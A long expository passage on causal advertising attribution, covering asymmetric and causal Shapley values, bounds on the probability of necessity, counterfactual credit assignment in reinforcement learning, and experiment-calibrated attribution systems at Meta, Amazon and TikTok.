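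Frye and colleagues tested the idea on a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They had age, sex, race and native country join before inputs such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network relies on. A root cause that works mainly through later steps gains credit in the same way when it joins first.

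*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) changes the worth function instead. The worth of a set is the expected outcome when someone sets the inputs in the set by intervention and lets the others follow from them. This splits each input's credit into a direct and an indirect part. The paper illustrates the method with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. It compares two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, that were both about 13 degrees, which is cool for October and warm for December. An ordinary calculation that treats season and temperature as unconnected explains both days in nearly the same way, by the temperature. The asymmetric value puts most of the weight on season, and the causal value gives credit to both season and temperature.

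This definition gives a third Shapley value for the shop where B follows A, with the no-ad revenue of 10 as the starting point. If the shop shows A, B follows automatically and revenue is 60, so B adds nothing after A. If B joins first, it adds 20, and A then adds 30.

| What presence and absence mean | Worth of A alone | Worth of B alone | Shapley credit: A, B | Credit if A always joins first: A, B |
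|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present ads shown, absent ads withheld | 20 | 30 | 20, 30 | 10, 40 |
| Present ads allowed, absent ads withheld | 20 | 10 | 30, 20 | 10, 40 |
| Present ads shown, absent ads left to take their course | 60 | 30 | 40, 10 | 50, 0 |

Letting A join first, to respect the causal order, gives it either the least or the most credit in Weitze's range, depending on what happens to an ad that has not yet joined.

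The result also depends on whether the worth function uses interventions. Frye and colleagues instead take the expected prediction among cases that share the known inputs. In the shop, everybody who saw B had also seen A, so the observed revenue for B alone would be 60. Under the proximate weighting, B joins first and is credited with all 50, which is the last-touch answer and lies outside Weitze's range.

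Heskes and colleagues point out another drawback of dropping symmetry. In their example, a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1, and each input then gets a credit of ¼. If the analyst declares that the first input causes the second, with a strength of zero, the asymmetric credits change to 0 and ½ even though the data are the same. The shop has the same problem when everyone sees B anyway, because letting A join first changes the credits for A and B from 20 and 30 to 10 and 40 even though A has no influence on who sees B. Heskes and colleagues still allow that asymmetric values may be preferable when the causal order comes from a clear order in time. They cite psychological work suggesting that people mostly credit or blame the root cause in a chain of events, whereas last-touch attribution credits the final step.

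The software package *shapr* (2025) calculates both kinds of value. The user has to supply the causal order and, for the causal version, also say which groups of inputs share a hidden common cause. An advertiser would have to make the same judgements about its channels before seeing any credits.

### When the worth depends on who arrives first

All these methods assign a worth to a set of ads. In 1994 Nowak and Radzik defined games in which the worth belongs to a sequence, so that A then B can be worth more than B then A. If the shop in the earlier example can show the ads in either order, and earns 60 with A first and 45 with B first, the two sequences are worth 50 and 35 above the baseline. Nowak and Radzik's value gives each ad the average, over both orders, of what it adds when it joins the end of the sequence. A adds 10 when it comes first and 15 when it comes second, so it gets 12.5.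 B adds 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so it gets 30.

These credits sum to 42.5, the average of 50 and 35, and no journey brings in that amount. A shop that always shows A first would leave 7.5 of its 50 unassigned. The average is a sensible summary only when both orders occur equally often.

Sánchez and Bergantiños proposed a different value for such games in 1997. Nowak and Radzik treat a player as contributing nothing if it adds nothing when it joins last, while Sánchez and Bergantiños also require that it add nothing at any other position in the sequence. Goyal, Doshi and Nath (2025), in *Sequential Solution Concepts in Cooperative Games with Generalized Characteristic Functions*, compare the two values on a game in which each of two players is worth 1 alone, and the pair is worth 1 if player 1 arrives first and 2 if player 2 does. Nowak and Radzik's value is 1 for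 player 1 and 0.5 for player 2, while Sánchez and Bergantiños's is 0.75 for each.

Goyal and colleagues object that both rules give a player the same credit whatever the actual order. They want each player's reward to depend on the sequence and to meet three conditions. The rewards should add up to what that sequence earned, no player's reward should fall when another arrives later, and every player should earn the most in the order that is best for the group. Giving each player what it adds on arrival meets the first two conditions but can fail the third. In the shop, A would get 10 in the better order and 15 in the worse one, so A's seller would prefer the worse order, in which A comes second.

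The shop can solve this by paying A 15 and B 35 when A comes first, and A 10 and B 25 when B comes first. Both sellers then prefer the order that earns more, and the payments average 12.5 and 30, which are Nowak and Radzik's figures. But Goyal and colleagues prove that in some three-player games no rule with all three features averages out to Nowak and Radzik's figures, and in others no rule has all three features.

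This work is about how to reward players for arriving in a good order. It assumes that they could arrive in any order, so it is of little use for a search ad that people reach only through a video.

### Deciding, reporting and paying

Weitze advises firms to reserve attribution for communication. A firm that can specify its decision and act on the answer should solve the decision problem directly. Suppose that in the shop where B follows A, A costs 32 per 100 users and B costs 10. Running neither ad earns nothing above the baseline, running A alone loses 22, and running both earns 50 − 42 = 8. Allowing only B earns nothing, since nobody reaches it. Running both is therefore the best choice, and the four figures from the eligibility experiment are enough to work this out.

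Both of Weitze's Shapley values put A below its cost of 32, so a manager who relied on either would drop A and forgo the 8. The version based on Heskes and colleagues gives A 40, so a manager who used it would keep A. The range of 10 to 50 includes the cost, so it doesn't settle whether to keep A. Weitze notes that a decision can be clear even when the credit is undetermined.

The bounds are for the remaining cases, where the decision isn't yet known, practical obstacles rule out the best policy, or the audience is too varied for one calculation. They also leave less room to choose a rule to reach a preferred conclusion, as the news-story experiment showed.

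The case for one agreed number is strongest when the number determines a payment. A shop cannot pay an agency "between 10 and 50", and if it paid every agency its maximum it would pay out 90 from revenue of 50. Some arrangements must divide the value before the final total is known. *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games (Extended Abstract)* (2025) studies groups that do this irrevocably as each member joins, and it requires that a member's expected share equal the Shapley value if the order of arrival is random. Agreeing on the rule before anyone has seen the data largely removes Weitze's worry about picking a convenient one. The remaining concern is how the rule makes the agencies behave, as it was in Berman's models.

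The agreed number still doesn't measure what would have happened without the ad. A manager would learn more from seeing both ends of A's range, with the question each one answers. Reporting both is easy with two ads that are each either seen or not, which is the only case Weitze's framework covers. Journeys with dozens of ad views, like those at JD.com, have many more joint effects to divide among the ads, and the ranges could easily become too wide to be useful.

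## Asking whether one particular outcome depended on an earlier step

Weitze's ranges, like the credits discussed earlier, describe averages over many users. A shop might instead ask whether one shopper who saw A, then B, and then bought would have made that purchase without A. An experiment can answer the question about averages but not this one, because nobody can observe the same shopper both with and without A. Withholding A from that shopper next month wouldn't answer it either, because the shopper will already have made the purchase.

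Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study this question through the probability of necessity, which Pearl had defined in 1999. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both did occur:

$$PN = P(\text{no purchase without A} \mid \text{saw A and bought})$$

### Bounds on one buyer's dependence

When the shop's ads help each other, 60 of 100 users buy after seeing both ads and 30 buy without A. The table gives three populations that fit these figures equally well.

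| Population | Buy either way | Buy only with A | Buy only without A | Never buy | Share of the 60 buyers who needed A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A never puts anyone off | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| Buying with A and buying without A are unrelated | 18 | 42 | 12 | 28 | 70% |
| Nobody buys either way | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100% |

An experiment that withholds A at random would find 60 and 30 in all three, however many users it included. If $p_1$ is the purchase rate with the ad and $p_0$ the rate without it, then for ads shown at random

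$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

which here gives a range from 0.3/0.6 = 50 per cent to 0.6/0.6 = 100 per cent. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow this range without a further assumption. If the ad never puts anyone off, which they call monotonicity, the answer is exactly the lower end. This is the ratio that JD.com's researchers calculated for a chart.

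The lower end of the range for the probability that a purchase depended on the ad exceeds 50 per cent whenever the ad more than doubles the purchase rate. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as the test of whether an exposure probably caused an illness. That test is cautious because the true probability may be higher.

Sales records can narrow the range if the shop combines them with an experiment. Suppose 50 of 100 users search for the shoe and see a search ad, and 40 of them buy. Of the other 50, 5 buy. Comparing the two groups suggests that at least 87.5 per cent of the 40 buyers needed the ad. The shop then withholds the ad from a random group, and 39 in 100 still buy. Sales fall by 6 per 100 users, so at least 6 of the 40 buyers needed the ad. Without the ad, 61 people don't buy, but 45 of them wouldn't have seen it anyway, so at most 16 of the 40 needed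 it. The range is now 15 to 40 per cent of the buyers who saw the ad.

Combining the data can also raise the estimate. In an invented lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, 16 of 1,000 trial patients die with a drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it, which suggests a 12.5 per cent chance that the drug caused a given death. Adding records of patients who chose for themselves raises this to 100 per cent, because the records imply that everyone who would have died anyway avoided the drug. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) starts from the same bounds and tightens them using partial knowledge of what causes what.

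These measures treat one cause at a time. Tian and Pearl consider them too crude for causes that work through several stages, as the steps of a journey do.

### Replaying one sequence

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the credit for one recorded sequence among all its steps. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. The agent's current rule for choosing actions is its policy. The agent may take a hundred actions before it receives a reward, and it learns faster if it can tell which of them mattered.

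The method replays the recorded run with some of its actions replaced.

1. The replay starts in the state where the recorded run began, with a chosen set Z of steps to replace.
2. At each step in Z, it draws an action from a baseline policy, which defines what the agent would do by default.
3. At every other step, it repeats the recorded action if it is in the recorded state. If an earlier replacement has led it somewhere else, the agent's normal policy chooses.
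4. If the state and the action both match the record, the replay keeps the recorded reward and next state, including any luck. Otherwise a simulator draws new ones.

Later steps can therefore change in response to a replacement, as they do in a total effect. If $Y^Z$ is the average total reward when the steps in Z are replaced, and T is the number of actions, the credit for action t is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\bigl(Y^{Z} - Y^{Z \cup \{t\}}\bigr)$$

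These are Shapley's weights. Players leave one at a time here instead of joining, but the value is the same because every leaving order is a joining order in reverse. The credits add up to the recorded reward minus the average reward with every action replaced.

The formula comes from *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025). It replaces sets of steps as well as single ones, so it credits both of the shop's ads when either one alone would have led a buyer to purchase. If replacing an ad means not showing it, each ad gets a credit of ½, even though removing just one would not have prevented the purchase.

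Each ad gets a Shapley credit of ½ if the buyer needed both ads, and also if either ad alone would have been enough. Each ad's probability of necessity is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the shop cannot tell from even a perfectly calculated credit whether this purchase depended on ad A.

### Skill and luck

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. The agent's first action selects either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, one last action earns 1 and the other earns 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin decides between 1 and 0 regardless of the last action. They argue that the last action deserves credit on the skill branch but not on the luck branch, and that the first action deserves more credit for choosing the skill branch.

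The credits are easy to work out in a version with only two actions, where the agent picks at random and the baseline is the same random policy. In a run that won on the skill branch, replacing only the last action lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.5. Replacing only the first lowers it to 0.75, because half the time the new draw is skill again and the recorded last action still wins. Replacing both gives 0.5. The last action accounts for a fall of 0.5 or 0.25, depending on which action is replaced first, and gets the average, 0.375. The first action accounts for 0.25 or 0, and gets 0.125.

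| Recorded run | Reward | Credit for first action | Credit for last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right last action | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Skill branch, wrong last action | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck branch, coin lands before the last action | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, coin lands after the last action | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The first action gets more credit for a lucky win than for a skilful one. This is reasonable for a single run, since choosing luck led to a reward of 1 and choosing skill would have earned 0.5 on average. When the coin loses, the credit is negative, and the first action's average credit over both results is zero. The ranking that Li and colleagues want appears only in that average.

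In the table's last row, an action that changes nothing gets credit. If the replay changes the last action, step 4 treats this as a new situation and flips the coin again, so a win may turn into a loss. The credit again averages zero over wins and losses. In the version that Li and colleagues use for training, the coin is flipped at the second of 100 steps, so replacing the last action can't change the result.

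These errors matter little for learning, because an agent learns from many runs. Li and colleagues prove that training on the credits pushes the policy, on average, in the same direction as training on the original rewards.

The experiments test how quickly agents learn. In one 100-step task, only the first action affects the final reward, and heavy random noise obscures every reward. The method found the best policy in all its runs, while the standard algorithms REINFORCE and PPO found it in about 58 per cent and 5 per cent of theirs, respectively. In the 100-step skill-and-luck task, several rival methods matched or beat it without noise, but it beat all of them with noise. The replay keeps much of the recorded noise, so that noise cancels out of the comparison.

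In another task, the agent has to choose correctly up to 25 times in a row, though it can get a smaller immediate reward by stopping. Every method began with one successful run to learn from. Only the new method succeeded with more than ten steps, and only with an added procedure for reusing the most informative past runs. It needed fewer runs than the other methods but not less simulation overall, because it used 16 replays per run.

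These tasks are all small, and the method needs a simulator that can restart from any state. The results show that the credits are useful on average, but they don't show that the credit in any single run is correct.

### Absent compared with what?

Replacing a step requires choosing what takes its place. Li and colleagues show how much this choice matters using an agent that must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, which takes 13 steps. With random moves as the baseline, all the steps get nearly equal credit, tapering off after the door opens. With a baseline that moves towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them anyway. The credit goes instead to fetching the key, opening the door and moving around the first room.

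In training, the baseline is the agent's own policy, which suits the question of whether an action did better than the agent's usual choice. The equivalent baseline for a shop, its usual practice, would work badly because an ad that the shop always shows would get no credit. Suppose a buyer would not have bought without the search ad, and the shop shows that ad in 90 per cent of such searches. The ad's credit is 1 compared with no ad, but only 0.1 compared with the shop's usual practice, because nine times in ten the replacement is the same ad. Over all journeys, including those without a purchase, credits measured against usual practice would average zero, since they compare the shop's practice with itself.

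Lee and colleagues defend comparing an event with what normally happens. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people prefer abnormal causes in explanations, so that lightning explains a forest fire better than oxygen does. But a shop deciding whether to withdraw an ad that it always shows needs "no ad" as the baseline, even though the ad, like the oxygen, is normally present. The baseline also needs to specify what would appear in the ad's place, because a rival's ad may fill the space.

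### A wish to buy that lasts

Applying the method to customers would also require a model of the customer in place of the simulator. The replay rules assume that chance events are independent from step to step and are redrawn when the state or action changes. But a customer's wish to buy can influence every step of the journey.

Suppose 10 of every 100 customers are keen. They open any email the shop sends on Monday, and they buy on Friday whether or not they were sent one. The other 90 don't open emails or buy. The shop emails a random half of its customers, and 10 per cent of each half buy, so the email has no effect on purchases.

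When the journey of a customer who opened the email and bought is replayed with no email as the baseline, the replay is no longer in the recorded state. It therefore draws Friday's result afresh from customers who got no email, of whom 10 per cent buy. The email gets a credit of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for a purchase it did not affect. The shop's data and the model's probabilities are both correct, but the replay does not account for this customer being keen.

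Each of the 90 emailed customers who did not buy adds −0.1 to the email's credit, so the total over all 100 customers is zero. Attribution reports usually leave out journeys without a purchase, and counting only the buyers would credit the useless email with 9 of the 10 purchases.

Li and colleagues say that their assumption doesn't restrict which processes the method can handle. Any process of this kind has a version with independent chance events and the same best policy, and "the assumption selects this representation". Such a version is enough for learning, which depends on averages. For one customer, though, the assumption amounts to choosing a row in the table of three populations without evidence. With a single ad, it gives the middle row, where 70 per cent of buyers needed A. Li and colleagues list the exclusion of related chance events as a limitation.

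*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) illustrates why data cannot settle the choice of mechanism. A mechanism can assign each outcome an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals the outcome's probability, then draw a random number to select the outcome. Rearranging the intervals leaves every probability the same, but it can change which outcome the same random number would have produced under another action. The paper proposes one mechanism, the Gumbel-max model.

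In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) calculate the range of answers given by all mechanisms that fit the data. In their toy example, they observe one move and ask where the process would have gone from a different state, which normally leads to two others with probabilities of 40 and 60 per cent. The observed move is consistent with any counterfactual probability from 0 to 100 per cent for each. The Gumbel-max model gives 35 and 65 per cent. Adding two assumptions narrows the range to exactly 40 and 60 per cent.

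One of these assumptions, counterfactual stability, allows the result to change only if some other result has become relatively more likely. In the shop, withholding A makes not buying more likely, so buyers can turn into non-buyers but not the reverse. This gives the 50 per cent in the table's first row. The drawback is that an ad that persuades some people to buy and puts off equally many gets no credit, even for the buyers it persuaded.

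*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) widens the ranges to allow for probabilities estimated from limited data. The method then searches for the smallest set of changed actions that would have improved the result under every model that fits.

Neither method would correct the email's credit, because both infer the chance events separately at each step. Everyone who opens the email buys, so the purchase gives no information about Friday's luck, and the predicted chance of buying without the email stays at 10 per cent. To correct the credit, the shop would have to add the lasting wish to its model, infer from the opened email that this customer was keen, and keep the customer keen in the replay. Alternatively, it could assume that the email never stops anyone from buying. Its experiment found equal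 purchase rates with and without the email, so under that assumption nobody's purchase depended on it.

### One day in an ad system

Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, explain a different kind of single event, a change on a particular day in the average number of ads that match each search query in Microsoft's search-advertising system. The inputs are the number of queries and the number of available ads in each of about 250 categories, such as health or travel. An "absent" input takes its value from the same weekday a week earlier.

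One method fits a model that predicts each category's figure from its inputs and its own figures from the previous 14 days. The error is the gap between the predicted and actual figures, and it stands for everything the model leaves out. The method then sets some inputs to last week's values, recalculates the figures with the same errors, and averages the differences using Shapley weights.

In simulations where the right answer was known, the method identified the more important of two changed categories nearly every time if the number of ads had changed, and 70 to 80 per cent of the time if the number of queries had changed. An ordinary Shapley calculation did no better than guessing. Each figure comes from only 20 simulations.

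On 4 December 2021, the real system matched 1 per cent more ads per query than a week earlier. The method attributes a rise of 6.5 per cent to changes in the number of ads and a fall of 5.6 per cent to changes in queries. Part of the fall came from hobby and leisure searches, which match few ads. Over 70 per cent of the extra searches in that category were about cheetahs, because it was International Cheetah Day. The result also depends on the baseline. The week before included Black Friday, when the number of ads matched per query was already high, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that an analyst might compare such days with two weeks earlier.

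Instead of drawing chance afresh, one can keep the model's error fixed when the inputs change. This would give the useless email no credit, because a buyer's error carries over to the replay without the email. But it works poorly for a single purchase, which either happens or doesn't. In the shop, the model predicts 0.6 for a buyer who saw both ads, so the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Without A, the result is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of a purchase, so A gets 0.3, even though the shop's figures imply a probability of necessity of at least 50 per cent.

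## Credit checked against randomised experiments at Amazon and elsewhere

Most of the credits described so far come from comparing recorded journeys that include an ad with journeys that don't, so targeting likely buyers can confound them. Suppose a shop aims an ad at 10,000 people, 2,000 of whom are keen on its shoes. Without the ad, 20 per cent of the keen people and 1 per cent of the others would buy. Seeing the ad raises the chance of buying by one percentage point in both groups. The system shows the ad to 1,800 of the keen people but only 800 of the others.

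The 2,600 people who see the ad make 394 purchases, a rate of 15.2 per cent. The other 7,400 make 112, a rate of 1.5 per cent. Comparing the two rates credits the ad with about 355 purchases, but it caused only 26. The Shapley value is also about 355, because there is only one ad to credit.

The shop can find the 26 by randomly picking another 10,000 people from the same audience and never showing them the ad. This group makes 480 purchases on average, against 506 in the first group. The comparison works because both groups contain the same mixture of people, including traits nobody recorded. INFORMS's *How measurable is online advertising?* (2019) gives a person's liking for the brand as an example of a trait that is very hard to measure.

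Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) give three reasons in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* why people who see a Facebook ad differ from people who don't. People who are online a lot see more ads and also buy more online. The delivery system shows ads more often to users it predicts will buy. An ad has to win an auction for each view, so who sees it also depends on competing bids.

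In Facebook's experiments, if the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows them the runner-up instead. The experiment compares the ad with whatever would have taken its place, while the advertiser's other marketing carries on. It doesn't hold later steps fixed, so it measures the ad's total effect.

### Facebook's experiments against statistical estimates

Gordon and colleagues studied 15 American campaigns from 2015 that had 1.6 billion ad views in total. They set the control groups aside, estimated each campaign's effect from the remaining users by matching and regression, and compared the estimates with the experimental results. In half the campaigns, every method's estimate of the percentage rise in purchases was off from the true figure by a factor of three. Most errors were overestimates, though some were large underestimates.

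They also asked how much a missing variable would have to explain to close the gap. For some campaigns, it would have to explain more than all the user data they had recorded, including a Facebook score that summarises thousands of behaviours.

A much larger study followed. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. Most measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons. The researchers had over 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own estimate of how likely that person was to respond. They tested two methods:

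- Propensity matching predicts each user's chance of seeing the ad, then compares people who saw it with people who had a similar chance but didn't.
- Double machine learning also predicts each user's chance of converting, and combines the two predictions in a way that limits the bias from errors in either.

The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage rise in conversions among people who saw the ad.

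| Source of the estimate | Early outcomes, such as viewing a page | Middle outcomes, such as filling a basket | Late outcomes, such as buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Propensity matching | 173% | 176% | 64% |

Both methods usually improved on a plain comparison of people who did and didn't see the ad, but large errors remained. Lewis and colleagues cite this study for median errors of 488 to 948 per cent, measured relative to the true lift. These figures look extreme partly because true lifts are small. For example, an estimate of 24 per cent when the true lift is 5 per cent is an error of 380 per cent.

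The researchers at JD.com hoped that recording many user characteristics would remove most of the confounding, but the Facebook results are strong evidence against this. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models, because who sees an ad depends on the state of each auction, and platforms run too many auctions to store all those details.

The methods did better on ads aimed at new customers than on ads aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. This fits the large credit that prior site visits received in the 2012 campaigns, since existing customers are more likely to buy anyway, and a method can wrongly credit those purchases to the ads or visits that came before them.

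None of these experiments tested a Shapley system, because each covered a single campaign rather than the division of credit along a journey. But a marginal contribution estimated from journeys is the same kind of comparison, and averaging many biased comparisons does not remove the bias.

### Predicting what an experiment would find

*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) trains a model on campaigns that had experiments, rather than trying to correct each campaign's own data as earlier work did. The model uses a campaign's summary figures to predict how many extra conversions each dollar brought, including for campaigns without an experiment. The inputs can include last-click counts, even though these are biased, because the model learns from the experiments how large the bias usually is.

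The test used 2,226 experiments at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Accuracy is the share of the variation between campaigns that the predictions explain, calculated on campaigns left out of the training.

| Information used | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Last-click conversions, taken as if all were caused by the ads | 0.19 |
| Model with campaign settings only, such as budget and audience | 0.35 |
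| The same, plus the conversion rate | 0.46 |
| The same, plus last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| All available information | 0.88 |

The 0.19 understates how useful last-click counts are to an advertiser. They rank campaigns in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But they exceed the true effect by a third on average and are twice the true effect in travel, so a single discount would not suit every industry.

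The model improves decisions less than one would expect from an increase of 0.19 to 0.88. If an advertiser keeps campaigns whose results pass a threshold, the model leads to a different decision from the experiment in 8 to 12 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for last-click counts.

The model also needs many experiments to train on. It explained 0.37 of the variation when trained on 50 experiments and 0.72 when trained on 400. For advertisers absent from the training data, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.72. Some inputs come from the same users as the experimental result, which could make the model look more accurate than it is, though Gordon and colleagues argue that this effect is small because the samples have a median of 7.4 million users. They also expect last-click counts to be less informative for search ads, because many people who search already intend to buy.

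### Amazon's credits

Gordon and Zettelmeyer also work at Amazon and co-wrote the paper by Lewis and colleagues on its attribution system. The system aims to assign credit in proportion to incremental effect. Experiments alone cannot do this because their results are noisy and apply to whole campaigns. Attribution models can score single steps, but their scores are biased, so Amazon uses the experiments to correct the models.

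In the simplest version, an experiment finds that a campaign caused 900 conversions where last touch counts 1,000. Amazon could then multiply last-touch credit by 0.9 in similar campaigns. The actual system combines several attribution models. With two of them, the prediction for campaign c is

$$\text{extra conversions}_c = \beta \times \text{last-touch credit}_c + \alpha \times \text{model credit}_c$$

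where the model credit comes from machine learning. Amazon chooses β and α to match the experiments as closely as possible, then applies the same weights to every single step. In the paper's example, β is 0.6 and α is 0.4. Three customers buy after seeing a brand-awareness ad, a product ad or both.

| Journey | Last-touch credit: brand, product | Model credit: brand, product | Amazon's credit: brand, product |
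|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Brand, product | 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.12, 0.88 |
| Brand, brand, product | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.24, 0.76 |
| **Total** | **0, 3** | **0.9, 2.1** | **0.36, 2.64** |

Amazon reports these totals as shares, 12 per cent for the brand ad and 88 per cent for the product ad.

Lewis and colleagues do not describe a Shapley step. One of their attribution models is a neural network that compares sales with and without ads and allows for interactions, but they do not publish the rule it uses to split a joint effect.

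The experiments check campaign totals, not the credit given to single steps. Suppose the machine-learning model had swapped the brand ad's credit for two customers, giving it 0.6 for the second and 0.3 for the third. The campaign totals would stay the same, and so would the weights, so no campaign-level experiment could show which version was right.

Turning the credits into shares also discards what the experiments measured about the baseline. If the experiments had measured half as many extra conversions, the weights would be 0.3 and 0.2 and the credits would fall to 0.18 and 1.32, but the shares would still be 12 and 88 per cent.

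Proportional credit has the same problem as using leave-one-out effects as weights. When either of the shop's ads is enough to produce the sale, separate experiments measure zero effect for both, so credit can't be divided in proportion to the effects.

Amazon has hundreds of thousands of experiments to learn from, covering most of its advertisers and campaign types. Lewis and colleagues say that they test predictions on experiments outside the training data, but they give no accuracy figures. The closest published figures are the Meta results, and Gordon and colleagues warn against assuming similar accuracy on other platforms. They say last-click counts are so useful because people on social media are browsing, not shopping. People usually visit Amazon to shop, so last-click counts may be less useful there.

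Amazon also uses the credits to train the systems that optimise advertisers' spending, so inaccurate credits can distort spending as well as reports. According to Gordon and colleagues, Meta has independently developed a similar approach for its own product, Incremental Attribution.

### New users who would have joined anyway

Cannibalisation occurs when an ad gets credit for a customer who would have arrived by an unpaid route. At TikTok, Li and colleagues measure it for new users as

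$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{new users the ads caused}}{\text{new users credited to the ads}}$$

If attribution credits a channel with 1,000 new users and an experiment shows that it caused 300, the rate of wrongly credited users is 70 per cent. The overcounts in TikTok's eight published comparisons correspond to rates of 64 to 77 per cent.

The model behind TikTok's daily correction uses the calendar, the state of the advertising and signals that track unpaid growth. Li and colleagues choose signals that changes to a campaign or its budget should not affect, because otherwise the model would attribute part of the effect of those changes to the signals.

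They tested the correction on 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets, training it each time only on earlier experiments. It cut the average error by 91 per cent. A rival model, which scored individual devices without this calibration, cut it by 69 per cent, but its estimates in the eight comparisons ranged from 75 per cent too low to 58 per cent too high.

TikTok's teams then adjusted their budgets to match the corrected figures, and the measured cannibalisation rate fell by about 15 percentage points. Without a comparison group that kept the old figures, it is hard to know how much of the fall came from the correction.

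The rate can also be negative when ads bring in more new users than they get credit for, perhaps because they prompt people to install the app later by an unpaid route. The system flags these cases for investigation but does not divide the extra users among campaigns, so these ads can still receive too little credit.

### Sharing the effect of simultaneous experiments

Neither Amazon's advertising system nor TikTok's correction uses the Shapley value, but researchers can also estimate its worth function from randomised experiments. Buchholz, Bellini and colleagues (2022) do this at Amazon Music in *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments*. Their players are simultaneous experiments, each showing new content to a random group of users. The worth v(S) is the average click-through rate of users for whom exactly the experiments in S are active, minus the average rate of users for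 whom none are active.

Users have different combinations active, so the method calculates a Shapley value for each combination T and weights it by P(T), the share of users who have it:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_T P(T)\,\phi_l^T$$

Here $\phi_l^T$ is the Shapley value of experiment l among the experiments in T. Suppose that in the shop whose ads help each other, 70 per cent of users see both ads, 10 per cent see only A, 10 per cent see only B and 10 per cent see neither. A's credit is 0.7 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 15, and B's is 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 23. They add up to 38, the average revenue above the baseline.

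Buchholz and colleagues applied the method to three experiments that ran for two weeks in July 2021, with millions of observations. Together the experiments lowered the click-through rate by 1.27 per cent. The table divides this figure in three ways, with the experiments labelled X, Y and Z.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the experiment against users without it | −1.33% | −0.87% | −1.28% | −3.48% |
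| Equal split of each combination's effect | −0.59% | −0.24% | −0.44% | −1.27% |
| Weighted Shapley value | −10.19% | +7.93% | +0.99% | −1.27% |

The equal split is GroupM's rule with the baseline subtracted. Only the Shapley values of X and Y are statistically distinguishable from zero. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that the company should switch X off.

That does not follow from the Shapley value. X did great harm when it ran alone, but the harm disappeared when Y and Z were also active, and about 66 per cent of users had all three. For those users, the comparison between X alone and no experiment gets a third of the weight in X's Shapley value. If each experiment reached the same share of users independently, only about 1.5 per cent of users had X alone and 0.2 per cent had none. The first row of the table averages over the combinations that users actually had, so it is a better guide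 to the effect of switching X off. Its confidence interval runs from −3.56 to +1.20 per cent, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

### A worth function from three years of shopping

Mukerji, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *Valuing an Engagement Surface using a Large Scale Dynamic Causal Model*, set out to estimate how much revenue Amazon would lose without an "engagement surface", their term for features that help people shop by answering questions, suggesting reorders or tracking parcels. Withholding the whole surface was too large a change to test in a randomised experiment, so they simulated its absence.

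Their model uses weekly records of about 100 million customers over three years, with some 2,000 variables for what each customer did. Leaving out a term for policy changes, its basic form is

$$S_t = \sum_{s<t} S_s\,\pi_{t,s} + f_t(X_0) + \nu_t, \qquad y_t = \sum_{s<t} S_s\,\beta_{t,s} + g_t(X_0) + \epsilon_t$$

where $S_t$ is the customer's behaviour in week t, $y_t$ is spending, $X_0$ is what was known about the customer at the start, and the last terms are noise. To remove a business, the simulation sets its variables to zero, predicts the following week's behaviour, and feeds that into the week after. Later behaviour can therefore respond, as in a total effect.

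In the Shapley calculation, v(S) is the simulated revenue when the businesses in S are at their actual levels and all others are at a baseline such as zero. Mukerji and colleagues use Shapley shares by default when valuations must match the revenue in the company's accounts.

The published tables show what the company would lose by shutting down each part separately, not the Shapley shares. With the whole surface's value in 2022 scaled to 100, its three channels are worth 21.1, 53.9 and 29.3, which add up to 104.3. The values of the top five feature groups add up to 121.3.

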